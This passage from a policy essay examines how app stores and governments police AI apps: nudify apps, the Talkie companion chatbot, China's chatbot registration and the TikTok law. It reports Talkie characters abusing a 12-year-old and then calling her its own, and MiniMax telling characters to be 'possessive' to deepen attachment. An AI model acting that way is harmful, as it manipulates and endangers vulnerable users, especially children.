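Apple also didn't have to keep its threat secret. A private warning might have made it easier for xAI to give way without appearing to lose a public fight. That is a fair reason for discretion during the negotiations, but a much weaker one after Apple had approved the app. By then Apple could have published its findings and the changes it had required, and users could have compared them with what Grok was still producing.

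## Nudify apps and the Talkie chatbot, and what app review catches

In January 2026, while Apple was privately pressing xAI to fix Grok, Apple's and Google's app stores carried dozens of lesser-known apps that could alter photographs in much the same way. These nudify apps use AI to make fake nude images of real people. A few advertise this openly, but many look like ordinary photo editors, video makers or face-swapping games and undress people only when a user asks. Both stores already prohibited such apps, so their presence is evidence of how well app review works.

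### What the stores require of AI apps

Apple's guidelines forbid "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and content that is "just plain creepy". Google's rules are more specific and ban apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even if the developer calls them a prank, according to *Broken Promises*, a January 2026 report by the American watchdog group Tech Transparency Project.

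Apple tightened the wording of its App Review Guidelines in mid-October 2026. According to AppleInsider's *Generative AI porn apps targeted in App Review Guidelines update* (2026), the changes were aimed at apps that make sexual images of people without consent and mislead reviewers about it. In a notice to developers quoted in Tsai's *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (2026), Apple explains that its ban on pornography already covered images an app generates, and that an app may not hide features during review and reveal them afterwards. Apps that host users' content must filter it, let people report it and let them block abusive accounts. Google's separate policy on AI-generated content makes developers responsible for what their apps produce and requires a way to report offensive results from inside the app.

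Many small AI apps send users' text and pictures to another company's model. Since November 2025, Apple has required developers to disclose when they share personal data with an outside AI provider and to get the user's permission first. Google has developers declare what data their apps collect and share. A test in *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project's second report, from April 2026, shows that disclosure can fail to protect the person in a picture. An iPhone app called Uncensored AI correctly warned that xAI might process the user's chats and images. The tester agreed, uploaded a picture of a clothed woman and received a topless version of it.

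Age ratings depend largely on how developers answer questions about their app's content. A Google spokesman told the Tech Transparency Project that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings on Google Play. In the Tech Transparency Project's January test, the video app DreamFace produced a topless dancing video from an ordinary photo, but it was rated for ages 13 and up on Google Play and 9 and up on Apple's store.

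### Why a reviewer can miss a harmful model

The model usually runs on the provider's servers, so a reviewer can check it and its content filters only by typing in requests and looking at the replies. A short test can easily miss a fault.

Suppose an app produces a forbidden image for one in 50 of the prompts a reviewer might try. A reviewer who tries ten of them has only about an 18% chance of seeing such an image. Users will try thousands of prompts, and some users will be deliberately looking for ones that produce forbidden images.

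The model can also change after approval, and sometimes the developer doesn't know what it will do. The Tokyo developer of Uncensored AI told the Tech Transparency Project that he used Grok to generate images and had "no idea" it could produce such extreme ones. He then tightened the moderation settings. Grok's own app refused to undress women in uploaded photos when the group tested it. Apple had pressed xAI to improve that app in January, but three months later xAI's model was still making nude images through another developer's app.

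### The Tech Transparency Project's two investigations

For both reports, researchers downloaded apps and tested whether they would undress fictional women in AI-generated photographs. They gave image and video apps a picture of a clothed woman and a written request to remove her clothes. With face-swapping apps, they tried to put a clothed woman's face onto a naked body. They used only free features, but also counted some apps that had no free features if the home screen offered templates for undressing people.

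| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the group found apps | Searches for "nudify" and "undress", plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC | Top ten results for each of seven search terms |
| Apple apps that could undress women | 47 | 18 of 46 tested |
| Google apps that could undress women | 55 | 20 of 49 tested |
| Downloads of these apps | 705 million | 483 million |
| Lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million |
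| Removed by Apple | 28 by Apple's count, 27 by the group's | 15 |
| Removed by Google | 31 | 7 |

The January totals count 38 apps twice because they were in both stores, so the group found 64 different apps. The fall in downloads between the reports doesn't show that the problem shrank, because the two samples were chosen differently. In the April report, about 40% of the apps returned by suggestive searches were harmful, but the share across the whole store would be far smaller.

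The download figures, which come from the analytics firm AppMagic, count every download of an app that could undress someone, including downloads by people who only wanted to animate a family photo. One app in the January report, AI Dress Up, had more than 10 million downloads and was presented as a way to try on outfits. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of its users made nude images.

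The group's definition was also broad. It counted apps that would put a woman in a bikini, which it considered a breach of Google's rule against degrading people. The developer of Kindroid, a companion app, replied that swimwear "is not sexual content under any standard definition". The lawyer for another app, Reface, said Google had investigated it after the January report and found it in full compliance. A picture of a stranger in a bikini, made without her consent, can humiliate her, but the totals would be more useful if the group had separated apps that produce pornography from apps whose status under the rules is arguable.

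The April report's most damaging evidence concerned the stores' own search and advertising systems. The researchers used new accounts on an iPhone and an Android phone so that past activity could not influence the results. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an ad for an app that could undress women. Google displayed a row of sponsored apps, several of them openly pornographic. Apple's autocomplete suggestions led to nine more nudify apps, and Google's led to two. The researchers also found 31 nudify apps that the stores rated as suitable for minors.

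The Tech Transparency Project suggests that revenue may explain why the companies were not more vigilant, since they take up to 30% of in-app purchases and also sell the advertisements. This is possible, but the sums are modest. Even at 30%, the two companies' combined share of the $122 million would be about $37 million over the apps' whole lifetimes. The cost of testing image apps thoroughly and arguing with the developers of legitimate ones seems at least as good an explanation.

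Exposure made some of the apps stricter. DreamFace and RemakeFace had both produced nude images in January, but produced nothing more revealing than bikinis when the group retested them. Collart, another video app, had shown a woman undressing in the street, but refused a similar request in March. AI Dress Up could already recognise nudity. It blurred the image and displayed an adult-content warning, but let the user tap to see the picture. Its Polish developer released a stricter Android version on the day he replied to the group.

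### Letters from San Francisco and a hidden network

In July 2026, San Francisco's City Attorney sent letters about 13 nudify apps in the app stores. Pal (2026), in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, reported on 18 July that Apple had removed several such apps after legal action accused it of leaving them available. That legal action was probably the San Francisco letters. Apple had already removed more than 40 apps after the watchdog's two reports, but nudify apps were still in its store.

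The next discovery was more troubling because the developers had set out to deceive reviewers. A WIRED investigation, which Tsai quotes, described more than 400 connected apps and websites, many of which claimed to offer everyday services such as language lessons or workout coaching but concealed tools for making explicit deepfakes from users' photos. The network had been publishing apps for around a year, at times dozens in a week. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

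Apple removed 19 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2 November 2026). The total of 400 includes websites and apps in Google's store, so this does not mean Apple left hundreds of others in place.

Tsai, a software developer who has long followed Apple's store, argues that review cannot defend against an app that changes its behaviour after approval. He finds it telling that Apple responded by strengthening guidelines that already prohibited the practice. He is right that a new rule doesn't help reviewers detect a hidden feature, though it may make the app easier to remove once somebody has found one. Apple could also do more after approval, such as retesting image apps from ordinary customers' accounts or looking for groups of developers who submit similar apps under different names. It should be able to spot a network that publishes dozens of apps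 a week, because it receives all of them.

### The European ban on nudification apps

The European Union has banned AI nudification apps themselves. According to the European Commission, the ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added it to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus.

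The ban does not appear to require app stores to search for nudify apps. The AI Act's prohibitions apply to those who place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. That description plainly fits the developer of a nudify app, but fits a store that carries someone else's app less well. Many of the developers in the Tech Transparency Project's reports gave addresses in China, Vietnam, Pakistan and other countries outside the EU, where a European authority would struggle to collect a fine.

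The ban could still affect the stores through the Digital Services Act, which Berlin's data protection commissioner used against DeepSeek. Stores risk liability under that law if they ignore a notice about plainly illegal content. Apple and Google could fairly call the legality of DeepSeek's data transfers a difficult question, but it would be much harder to say that about an app with a template for removing a woman's clothes. A general photo editor with a weak filter is a less obvious case, and regulators and stores may well disagree about it.

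### Talkie, an adult app with child users

Talkie is a companion app in which people chat and role-play with AI characters, often romantically. Users can create characters for others to talk to. The Shanghai company MiniMax launched it in 2023 and runs it through a subsidiary in Singapore. Talkie had about 11 million monthly users across its app and website in October 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026). Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, together brought in more than 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024.

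Australia's ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, published a joint investigation of Talkie on 25 November 2026. Parents in Australia and the United States described sexual and abusive conversations between the app's characters and their children. *苹果紧急出手，超5000万下载量的AI聊天软件，竟把12岁女孩骂哭了* (凤凰网, 2026) describes one case in which a 12-year-old girl asked a character for the nastiest words it knew, and it called her worthless. When she said she was crying, it apologised, praised her looks and told her she belonged to it.

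Internal documents suggest that MiniMax deliberately encouraged users' attachment to its chatbots. *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company aimed to "continuously deepen emotional bonds" with users and told engineers to penalise chatbots that could not keep a conversation going. In code it published, MiniMax told characters to be "close, protective, and possessive". Users spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on Talkie and Xingye.

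Apple removed Talkie worldwide after the reporters asked it for comment, and gave sexual content as the reason, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). Reuters placed the removal in the week of 23 November, but a tracking service cited by Faisal recorded the app disappearing on 17 and 18 November from all 51 national stores that carried it. The earlier date is more likely, since Apple acted before the investigation came out and most news organisations learned of the removal only afterwards.

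Talkie was still on Google Play on 24 November, where it had more than 50 million downloads. On 28 November Kowalski (2026), in *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store*, found the American listing still up and the app still rated "Teen". Reuters, however, reported an 18+ rating in both stores. Google Play ratings can vary by country, which may explain the difference. The Tech Transparency Project had also found the app rated 13 and up in April, when it appeared as a sponsored result in a Google Play search for "AI NSFW" ("NSFW" is a common label for adult material).

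The adult rating did not keep children out where it applied. A survey by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that around 50,000 Australians aged 10 to 17 had used Talkie. In the United Kingdom, about 3% of children aged 8 to 14 visited it in a single month, according to figures from the regulator Ofcom that 凤凰网 cites. Talkie asked users to state their own age. Its terms barred only children under 14 or under 16, depending on the country, so a 16-year-old could sign up without lying about their age, even though Apple rated the app 18+.

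An app store reviewer would have had trouble finding Talkie's worst problems. When the Tech Transparency Project asked the app to undress a woman in a photo, it refused and cited its safety guidelines, although it did put her in a bikini, so a quick test for nudity would have been fairly reassuring. The harm to children came from long conversations, often with characters that other users had written after Apple approved the app.

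However, Apple had more warning than usual. Faisal reports that Apple had already removed Talkie in 2024 over objectionable content from users, and that MiniMax released a new version in 2025. Well before November 2026, the Herald Sun, an Australian newspaper, had also reported that children were having sexualised conversations on the app and becoming distressed over it. A child in grade five reportedly arrived at school upset because his mother had deleted "his girlfriend" from his iPad. Given this history, Apple should have checked the new version more closely and more often.

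### Laws that make stores check ages

Some governments want app stores to establish users' ages, so that each app doesn't have to rely on what a child types in. Utah passed the first such law in the United States in March 2025, and Texas followed two months later. Under both laws, the store must verify each account holder's age group and link a minor's account to a parent's. The parent must approve each download or purchase. The store also gives the user's age group to the app's developer, who can no longer claim not to know that a user is a child.

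The Texas law was due to start on 1 January 2026, but a federal judge suspended it in December 2025 because he found that it probably violated the right to free speech. He compared it to a law requiring bookshops to check every customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before selling a child a book. Texas appealed. Utah's legislature originally set the main duties in its law to start in May 2026. Courts and legislatures could later change either state's timetable, so these dates alone don't show that stores in either state were checking ages in December 2026.

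In 2025, Australia's online safety regulator registered industry codes that apply to both app stores and AI companions. The codes focus on keeping minors away from adult material, whereas the American laws require a parent's consent for apps of every kind. Australia's government also plans to impose a "digital duty of care" on the makers of companion apps themselves. Faisal reports that they would face fines of up to A$100 million for failures involving emotional dependence.

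A reliable age check would have made Talkie harder for children to get. The 凤凰网 article describes an American mother who discovered that her daughters, aged 10 and 13, had been secretly using it on a spare phone and deleting it after each session. If the phone had been tied to a child's account, each new download would have needed her approval. The check would have failed if the girls had used an adult's account.

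Such laws also depend on accurate ratings. Once a store has verified that a user is 14, it can refuse an app rated 18+, but an app rated "Teen" would need only a parent's consent, and a parent who trusts the label might well give it. So even if the age check works perfectly, a child could install Talkie if the developer's answers have produced the wrong rating.

The same laws also burden adults, because a store has to establish their ages too in order to identify the children, even if they only want a weather app. Kraakman wanted lawmakers to weigh this kind of harm to third parties before making a gatekeeper liable, and it is central to the dispute in Texas.

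### Whether review works before release

In each case, Apple or Google removed apps after an outsider complained. Journalists or campaigners prompted the removals in January, April and November, and legal action prompted those in July. The Tech Transparency Project needed no special access for the first two rounds. It used two phones, free features and a list of obvious search terms, and either company could have run the same test every week.

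This evidence is biased because it covers only apps that the first review failed to catch. Rejected apps never reach the public and seldom make the news, so Apple and Google may have turned away far more nudify apps than they let in.

The companies have figures that would show how many nudify apps they catch themselves. On 1 April 2026, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked Apple's chief executive in a letter how many nudify apps the company had found through its own processes, how many reports it had received from users and what it had done about them. The office requested answers by 1 May, but Apple does not appear to have published any. Apple would have had good reason to publish the figures if it had found most of these apps itself.

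Review before release does not reliably stop AI apps that break the rules only when a user prompts them to, and it works even less well against developers who hide what their app does. Outside complaints have often worked within days of reaching the company. But they cover only what somebody has had time to investigate, and they come after people have used the app. DreamFace had over 10 million downloads by the time the watchdog tested it.

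### What removal does when the service has a website

Apple's removal of Talkie stopped new downloads on iPhones, but copies that people had already installed kept working, according to Faisal. So did the website, which eSafety lists alongside the apps in its guide for parents. A child without the app could still open the website in an iPhone's browser or install the app on an Android phone.

The effect of the removal on Talkie's use is unknown. The estimate of 11 million monthly users dates from before the removal and doesn't separate the app from the website. Some children probably won't look for the website, especially those who would have come across Talkie while browsing the store. Children already attached to a character have the strongest reason to find another way to use it, and the investigators were most worried about them.

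Removal probably does more against a nudify app that depends on the store for customers. It takes the app out of the search results and advertisements that led people to it, and ends new sales through Apple's payment system. A user who is only curious may give up. But the network that WIRED exposed had its own websites, and a website works as well as an app for someone with a particular victim in mind.

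Unlike those developers, MiniMax is a listed company with a reputation to protect, and it wanted to be in Apple's store enough to return once before. Apple can therefore ask for substantial changes before readmitting Talkie, including a real age check and limits on how characters talk to minors. Because the characters run on MiniMax's servers, the company could also apply those changes to the website and the Android app.

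## China's registration of AI apps

China requires companies to put a chatbot through a government check before offering it to the public, and app stores may not carry one that hasn't passed. Apple and Google, by contrast, mostly acted on complaints. China also filters foreign websites, so people can't use a foreign chatbot through its website instead, as they can in most other countries.

### From the model to the app store

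China introduced these rules in stages. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), begins with a March 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms. It required providers whose algorithms could influence public opinion to file them with the state and carry out a security assessment. In January 2023, a second regulation extended filing to "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated text, sound and images. The Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China, so a person who runs downloaded weights at home doesn't need to file anything.

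A company that wants to release a chatbot as a phone app now goes through four steps:

1. It tests the model and writes a safety assessment.
2. It files the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, through the regulator's local office. If the app only calls a model that another company has filed, the local office registers it instead.
3. It files the app itself with the industry ministry.
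4. It submits the app to the stores, which must check the paperwork.

The safety assessment is the most demanding step. ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a translation of official guidance from 2024, tells providers to submit the assessment report when they file. To pass, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a test of 1,000 or more questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The set it should answer includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

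A national standard followed in 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the final version includes much more on keeping personal data and copyrighted works out of training data. CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

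The app filing in step 3 applies to apps of every kind, including "mini programs", which run inside apps such as WeChat without installation. According to the law firm Global Law Office (2023), the ministry announced the requirement in August 2023 and gave existing apps until the end of March 2024 to file. The developer submits its documents to an app store or hosting company, which verifies the developer's identity and forwards the application. The provincial authority then has 20 working days to process it.

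Stores may not distribute an app that lacks this filing, network companies may not connect it, and phone makers may not pre-install it. An Android user might still sideload the app, but it would have no lawful host in China to connect to. For AI apps, the deep synthesis regulation also requires stores to check that the developer has completed the safety assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove the app if not.

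In Kraakman's terms, this makes a Chinese store a bouncer, because the state has already required tests and the store only has to check for a number. But a provider can change its model after filing, so the authorities also have to look for violations later. *人工智能月刊* (2026), published by the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules.

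The campaign's total is over six times the number on the official lists. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) lists 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or features as of 31 October 2026. At the end of 2025 the counts were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The campaign's total covers breaches of any kind, so it doesn't show how many products had skipped registration, but filing and registration clearly haven't kept every offending product off the market.

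### Apple's removals in China

Apple had been removing apps in China for years before chatbots arrived. In January 2017 the CAC ordered every app store operating in the country to register, to make clear who was responsible for illegal apps. Apple had recently withdrawn the New York Times' apps, IBTimes UK reported. That summer it began removing VPN apps whose makers had no government licence, and it later told two US senators that it had removed 674 of them that year. It then removed games that lacked the correct licences. AppleInsider's *Apple removes over 100 ChatGPT-like apps from China's App Store* lists three rounds of removals, of about 30,000, 94,000 and 44,000 games.

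On 1 August 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 apps that offered services like ChatGPT's. In a notice quoted by the South China Morning Post, Apple told developers that the apps "include content that is illegal in China". It cited the tighter rules on deep synthesis and generative AI, and told developers to comply with them and get a licence from the industry ministry. A developer of OpenCat, one of the removed apps, made the notice public.

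Many such apps did little more than pass questions to a foreign model, so they had no filed model to name. The removed apps also included some from Chinese companies, such as iFlytek's chatbot Spark, which had launched with much publicity on 29 June, according to 9to5Mac (2023). Another removed app, ChatGAi Plus, had ranked ninth among paid apps in Apple's Chinese store.

The state can also order apps removed for reasons other than missing paperwork. In April 2024 Apple withdrew WhatsApp and Threads, and said the CAC had ordered this on national security grounds. Fortune (2024) reported that Telegram and Signal disappeared as well.

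### Closing the website

DeepSeek's website stayed available in Italy after its app was removed from the country's app stores. In China, a foreign chatbot's website may also be blocked by the national filtering system, usually called the Great Firewall. The Interim Measures give the CAC a legal basis for this blocking by letting it call for "technical measures" against foreign AI services that break Chinese law.

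The Great Firewall is harder to get around than the DNS blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia, because switching to a public resolver doesn't help. Equipment on the network detects lookups of forbidden names and sends back a forged answer, which arrives before the real one whichever resolver the user has chosen. It can also drop traffic to addresses on a blocklist. Browsers normally send a site's name unencrypted when they open an encrypted connection, so the equipment can read the name and cut the connection.

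VPNs get around all of these controls, so the system tries to detect them too. Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023) worked out one of its methods in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*. Some tools for evading censorship encrypt everything they send, including the opening of the connection, which makes their traffic look like random data. From late 2021, the firewall blocked connections that looked too random and let through those that looked like ordinary traffic, for example because they began with readable text. The researchers estimated that the method would wrongly block about 0.6% of normal traffic if applied everywhere. The firewall reduced such errors by applying it only to certain foreign data centres, and to roughly a quarter of the connections to them.

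American AI companies such as OpenAI also refuse users in China, so a working VPN may not be enough for a person in Beijing to use their services. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its refusal to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. China's filtering and the companies' refusals serve different purposes, but each makes the other more effective. If China stopped filtering ChatGPT, OpenAI would still refuse most people there.

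### How many people get around it

Nobody has a reliable current figure for how many people in China evade the filtering. A 2010 study by Harvard's Berkman Center estimated that no more than 3% of internet users in heavily filtered countries used circumvention tools. That estimate is old and not specific to China, and people may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they use an unlicensed VPN.

The best evidence on why the number might be low comes from an experiment by Yuyu Chen and David Yang, published in 2019 as *The Impact of Media Censorship*. Starting in late 2015, they followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them a free tool for getting past the firewall. Nearly half of those students never activated it, and almost none of those who activated it spent time on blocked foreign news sites. The experiment had removed most of the cost and technical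 difficulty of reading foreign news, so these can't have been the main obstacles.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news, partly through quizzes with small rewards for correct answers. These students read much more of it and continued after the rewards stopped. They learned more about events that Chinese media censored and came to trust the government less. The students' initial lack of interest seems to have come partly from not knowing what they were missing.

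The result may not carry over fully to AI, because a chatbot can help students with coursework immediately, while they can ignore foreign news for years without inconvenience. The scientists in China who used ChatGPT for their preprints in 2023 evidently thought it was worth the effort to get access.

People also react differently when they lose something they already use. China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that the block led many Chinese users to get VPNs, which some then used to reach other blocked services such as Twitter. Far fewer people in China were in the habit of using ChatGPT when the filtering began, because it had never launched there legally.

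### Making evasion not worth the trouble

The Great Firewall mostly makes access slow, unreliable or expensive, which Roberts, in her book *Censored*, calls "friction". It doesn't make access impossible, which would require stopping everyone, including engineers and people with friends abroad. Whether friction is enough depends on what else people can use.

Suppose a student thinks ChatGPT is worth 100 yuan a month, and that getting a VPN and a foreign account takes money and effort worth 40 yuan. With no alternative, the student gains 60 yuan by evading the block. If a free Chinese chatbot arrives that the student values at 80 yuan, ChatGPT is only 20 yuan better, which is less than the 40 yuan needed to reach it. The student then stops evading the block, so it has become effective for this student even though the filtering hasn't improved.

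China had almost no legal substitutes for ChatGPT when it came out, and now has hundreds. In December 2025 the country had 602 million users of generative AI, or 42.8% of the population, more than double the number a year earlier, according to official figures in ECNS's *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025* (2026). The figures don't separate domestic services from foreign ones, but foreign services reached through VPNs are unlikely to account for much of the growth. The block probably also helped create the substitutes by reserving a very large market for Chinese companies.

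A better Chinese model does little to reduce the value of a foreign one to people who want what a registered chatbot may not provide, such as a frank account of the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Chen and Yang's results suggest that this group is small but could grow if more people saw some of what the firewall blocks.

### Apple's own AI features

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features built into Apple's devices, shows what a foreign company has to change to enter the Chinese market. Apple introduced it elsewhere in 2024, with ChatGPT available for some requests, but Chinese customers waited two more years for it.

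In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven AI services built into phones had completed filing. Sina's *上线在即？Apple智能完成生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026) lists services from Apple, Samsung and Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei and Xiaomi. Apple still needed another clearance before it could launch its service, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the industry ministry's licence records for Apple's folding phone, updated in October, included the filing numbers of three models. A phone needs this licence to connect to Chinese networks, so the state can check built-in AI even when no app store is involved.

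Developers received a test version in November, and Apple has scheduled the public release for December 2026. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) describes the main differences from the version sold elsewhere:

- Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes ChatGPT's place.
- Requests that need a server go to computers in China instead of Apple's own Private Cloud Compute.
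- The phone downloads a filter that checks content on the device.
- Apple has left out its rebuilt Siri assistant and the image generator Image Playground for now.

Phones sold in mainland China keep this version even when their owners travel abroad. Unlike geo-blocking, this restriction depends on where Apple sold the phone, so a VPN doesn't remove it either. Owners can still open a foreign chatbot in a browser while abroad.

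### The costs, and the case for the system

Political censorship is the most serious drawback. Because a company must show that its model gives acceptable answers before launch, it has to build the state's limits into the product. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu found that Chinese models refused questions about Chinese politics far more often than foreign models did, and made more errors when they did answer. This censorship can be harder to notice than a blocked website, because someone who gets a fluent but incomplete answer may not realize that anything is missing.

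The effect on competition is mixed. The rules shut out foreign chatbots, and iPhone owners in China went two years without features that Apple sold elsewhere. Jiang reported in *China's small independent developers see local innovation being stifled* that some small developers feared the app filing would hold back new work, because it requires every provider to submit its business details. A large company can employ people to handle this, but a lone programmer with a free app may give up. Still, the number of filed services has grown, which shows that the rules have not prevented competition among Chinese AI companies.

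Officials present the app filing as a way to curb online scams, and the CAC says that filing AI services promotes both innovation and orderly use. Beijing's authorities said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Two months is tolerable for a large company but slow in an industry that replaces its models several times a year.

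The strongest argument for the system is that it makes somebody answerable for each app. Stores and regulators know who the developer is, and a live AI app must display the name and number of the model it uses. Similar rules would have helped with many of the nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores, because their developers were hard to trace and few users could identify the models they used. The authorities have published counts of products punished and posts deleted, but these don't show whether Chinese users suffer fewer scams or less abuse as a result. A government could require apps to name their developer and model without testing a chatbot's political answers or filtering foreign websites.

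## TikTok and ICEBlock, two removals from American app stores

App stores in China must reject chatbots that have no state filing. American stores have no such general duty, but Apple and Google have also removed apps in the United States under government pressure. In January 2025 they delisted TikTok because they faced enormous fines under an Act of Congress if they kept it. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, after the attorney general demanded it, although no law required Apple to comply.

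Neither app is a chatbot, but a government that wanted an AI app out of American stores could try either method.

### A law aimed at stores and hosting companies

President Trump first tried to ban TikTok and the messaging app WeChat by executive order in 2020. Federal courts suspended both bans. In the WeChat case, a judge in California cited the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the hardship for a minority community that relied on the app to communicate. The Biden administration withdrew the orders in 2021, and Congress later took up the question.

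The US Congress's *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024) makes it unlawful to distribute, maintain or update certain foreign-controlled apps in the United States, whether through an app store or by hosting them. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of TikTok Under the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024) explains that the definition expressly includes apps run by TikTok or its parent, ByteDance. The House committee behind the bill warned in *House Report 118-417* that hostile countries could use such apps to collect data on Americans, spy on them and spread propaganda. It compared the bill to limits on foreign ownership of broadcasters, which are more than a century old.

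A company that breaks the law faces a civil fine of up to $5,000 for each American user who accesses, keeps or updates the app as a result. A store that let one million people download TikTok could owe $5 billion. If a court counted all of TikTok's roughly 170 million American users, the maximum would be $850 billion. Users face no penalty. American companies may not host TikTok's website, but internet providers don't have to block it.

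ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling TikTok's American business before 19 January 2025. The sale had to end Chinese control and any cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was well advanced.

### The Supreme Court's reasons

TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025.

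The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and treated the law as content-neutral, because the government's worry about Chinese access to Americans' data had nothing to do with what anyone said on TikTok. A content-neutral law must serve an important public interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. The Court accepted that keeping the data of 170 million people from a foreign adversary was such an interest. It also found the restriction acceptable because TikTok could continue under a new owner.

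The government also argued that China might secretly manipulate which videos Americans saw. This argument was harder to defend under the First Amendment because it concerned speech itself. The Court did not rely on it because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow and depended on TikTok's size and the amount of sensitive data the app collected.

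### Delisting, return and sale

Apple and Google removed TikTok on the evening of 18 January, and TikTok shut down its own service in the United States. The service came back the next day, after President-elect Trump promised not to punish the companies that supported it. On 20 January he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days. The order did not include the certification that the Act required for an extension.

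The two stores didn't restore TikTok until 13 February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them in writing that they would face no penalties. They had waited because an executive order can't repeal an Act of Congress, and a later administration might have sued them over anything they did in the meantime. Trump issued four more orders that year to delay enforcement while he arranged a sale.

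The deal closed on 22 January 2026. A new joint venture took over TikTok's American data, its content moderation and the security of its algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the Act would treat the venture as foreign-controlled. It also kept parts of the business, including advertising and shopping, and licensed its algorithm to the venture. Critics doubted that this ended cooperation with ByteDance over the algorithm, but the Act leaves that judgment to the president, who had approved the deal.

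People who already had TikTok mostly kept using it while it was out of the stores. In late January 2025, the internet company Cloudflare measured address lookups for TikTok at about 10% below their level before the shutdown. Lookups are not a count of users, and some of the fall probably came from people who had switched to rival apps around the time of the shutdown. The delisting stopped new downloads from the stores, but in early February TikTok began letting Android users install the app directly from its website. The delisting lasted less than four weeks, so the number of phones with TikTok installed had little time to fall.

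The American law did more to change TikTok's ownership than to restrict its use. India's 2020 ban took away most of ByteDance's Indian users but did not lead to a sale, whereas the American law allowed ByteDance to keep part of the business. The threat of fines on other companies gave ByteDance a strong reason to negotiate, even though the government never collected any.

### Whether the law covers a chatbot

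The Act has two routes to a ban. The first applies to any app or website run by ByteDance, TikTok or their subsidiaries, whatever it does. It automatically covers ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which may explain why Apple stopped Americans from downloading Doubao in 2026, even with Chinese store accounts. Under the same route, Apple delisted ByteDance's AI homework app, Gauth, along with TikTok in January 2025.

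The second route allows the president to add other companies. After giving public notice and sending Congress a public report, the president must find that a "covered company" is controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and poses a significant threat to national security. DeepSeek plainly meets the foreign-control test, but the definition of a covered company is harder to satisfy because Congress wrote it with social networks in mind.

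| What the company's app or website must do | A chatbot such as DeepSeek's | Talkie |
|---|---|---|
| Let people create accounts to generate, share and view text, images or similar content | Yes, if it has a sharing feature | Yes |
| Have more than 1 million monthly users in at least two of the three months before the president's decision | Very likely | Yes, about 11 million in October 2026 |
| Let at least one user produce or distribute content that other users can view | Only through a sharing feature | Yes |
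| Let at least one user view content that other users generated | Only through a sharing feature | Yes |

In an ordinary chatbot, each person sees only their own questions and the model's replies. The model is not a user, so its replies aren't "content generated by other users". A chatbot with no way to share conversations therefore falls outside the definition.

Many chatbots, however, let users share a conversation through a link. The person who shares it wrote part of what others read, and the Act requires only that "one or more" users can do this. On a literal reading, one sharing button could make a chatbot company a covered company. But a court might hesitate to base a national ban on such a minor feature, and the company could remove the button. The Act is therefore an unreliable tool against an ordinary chatbot, even if the chatbot collects a lot of data.

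The companion app Talkie fits the Act much better, because its users write characters for one another and its owner is based in Shanghai. The president could probably use the Act against Talkie if he found that it threatened national security, but harm to children, the main complaint about the app, would not be enough.

### What a similar law for AI would need

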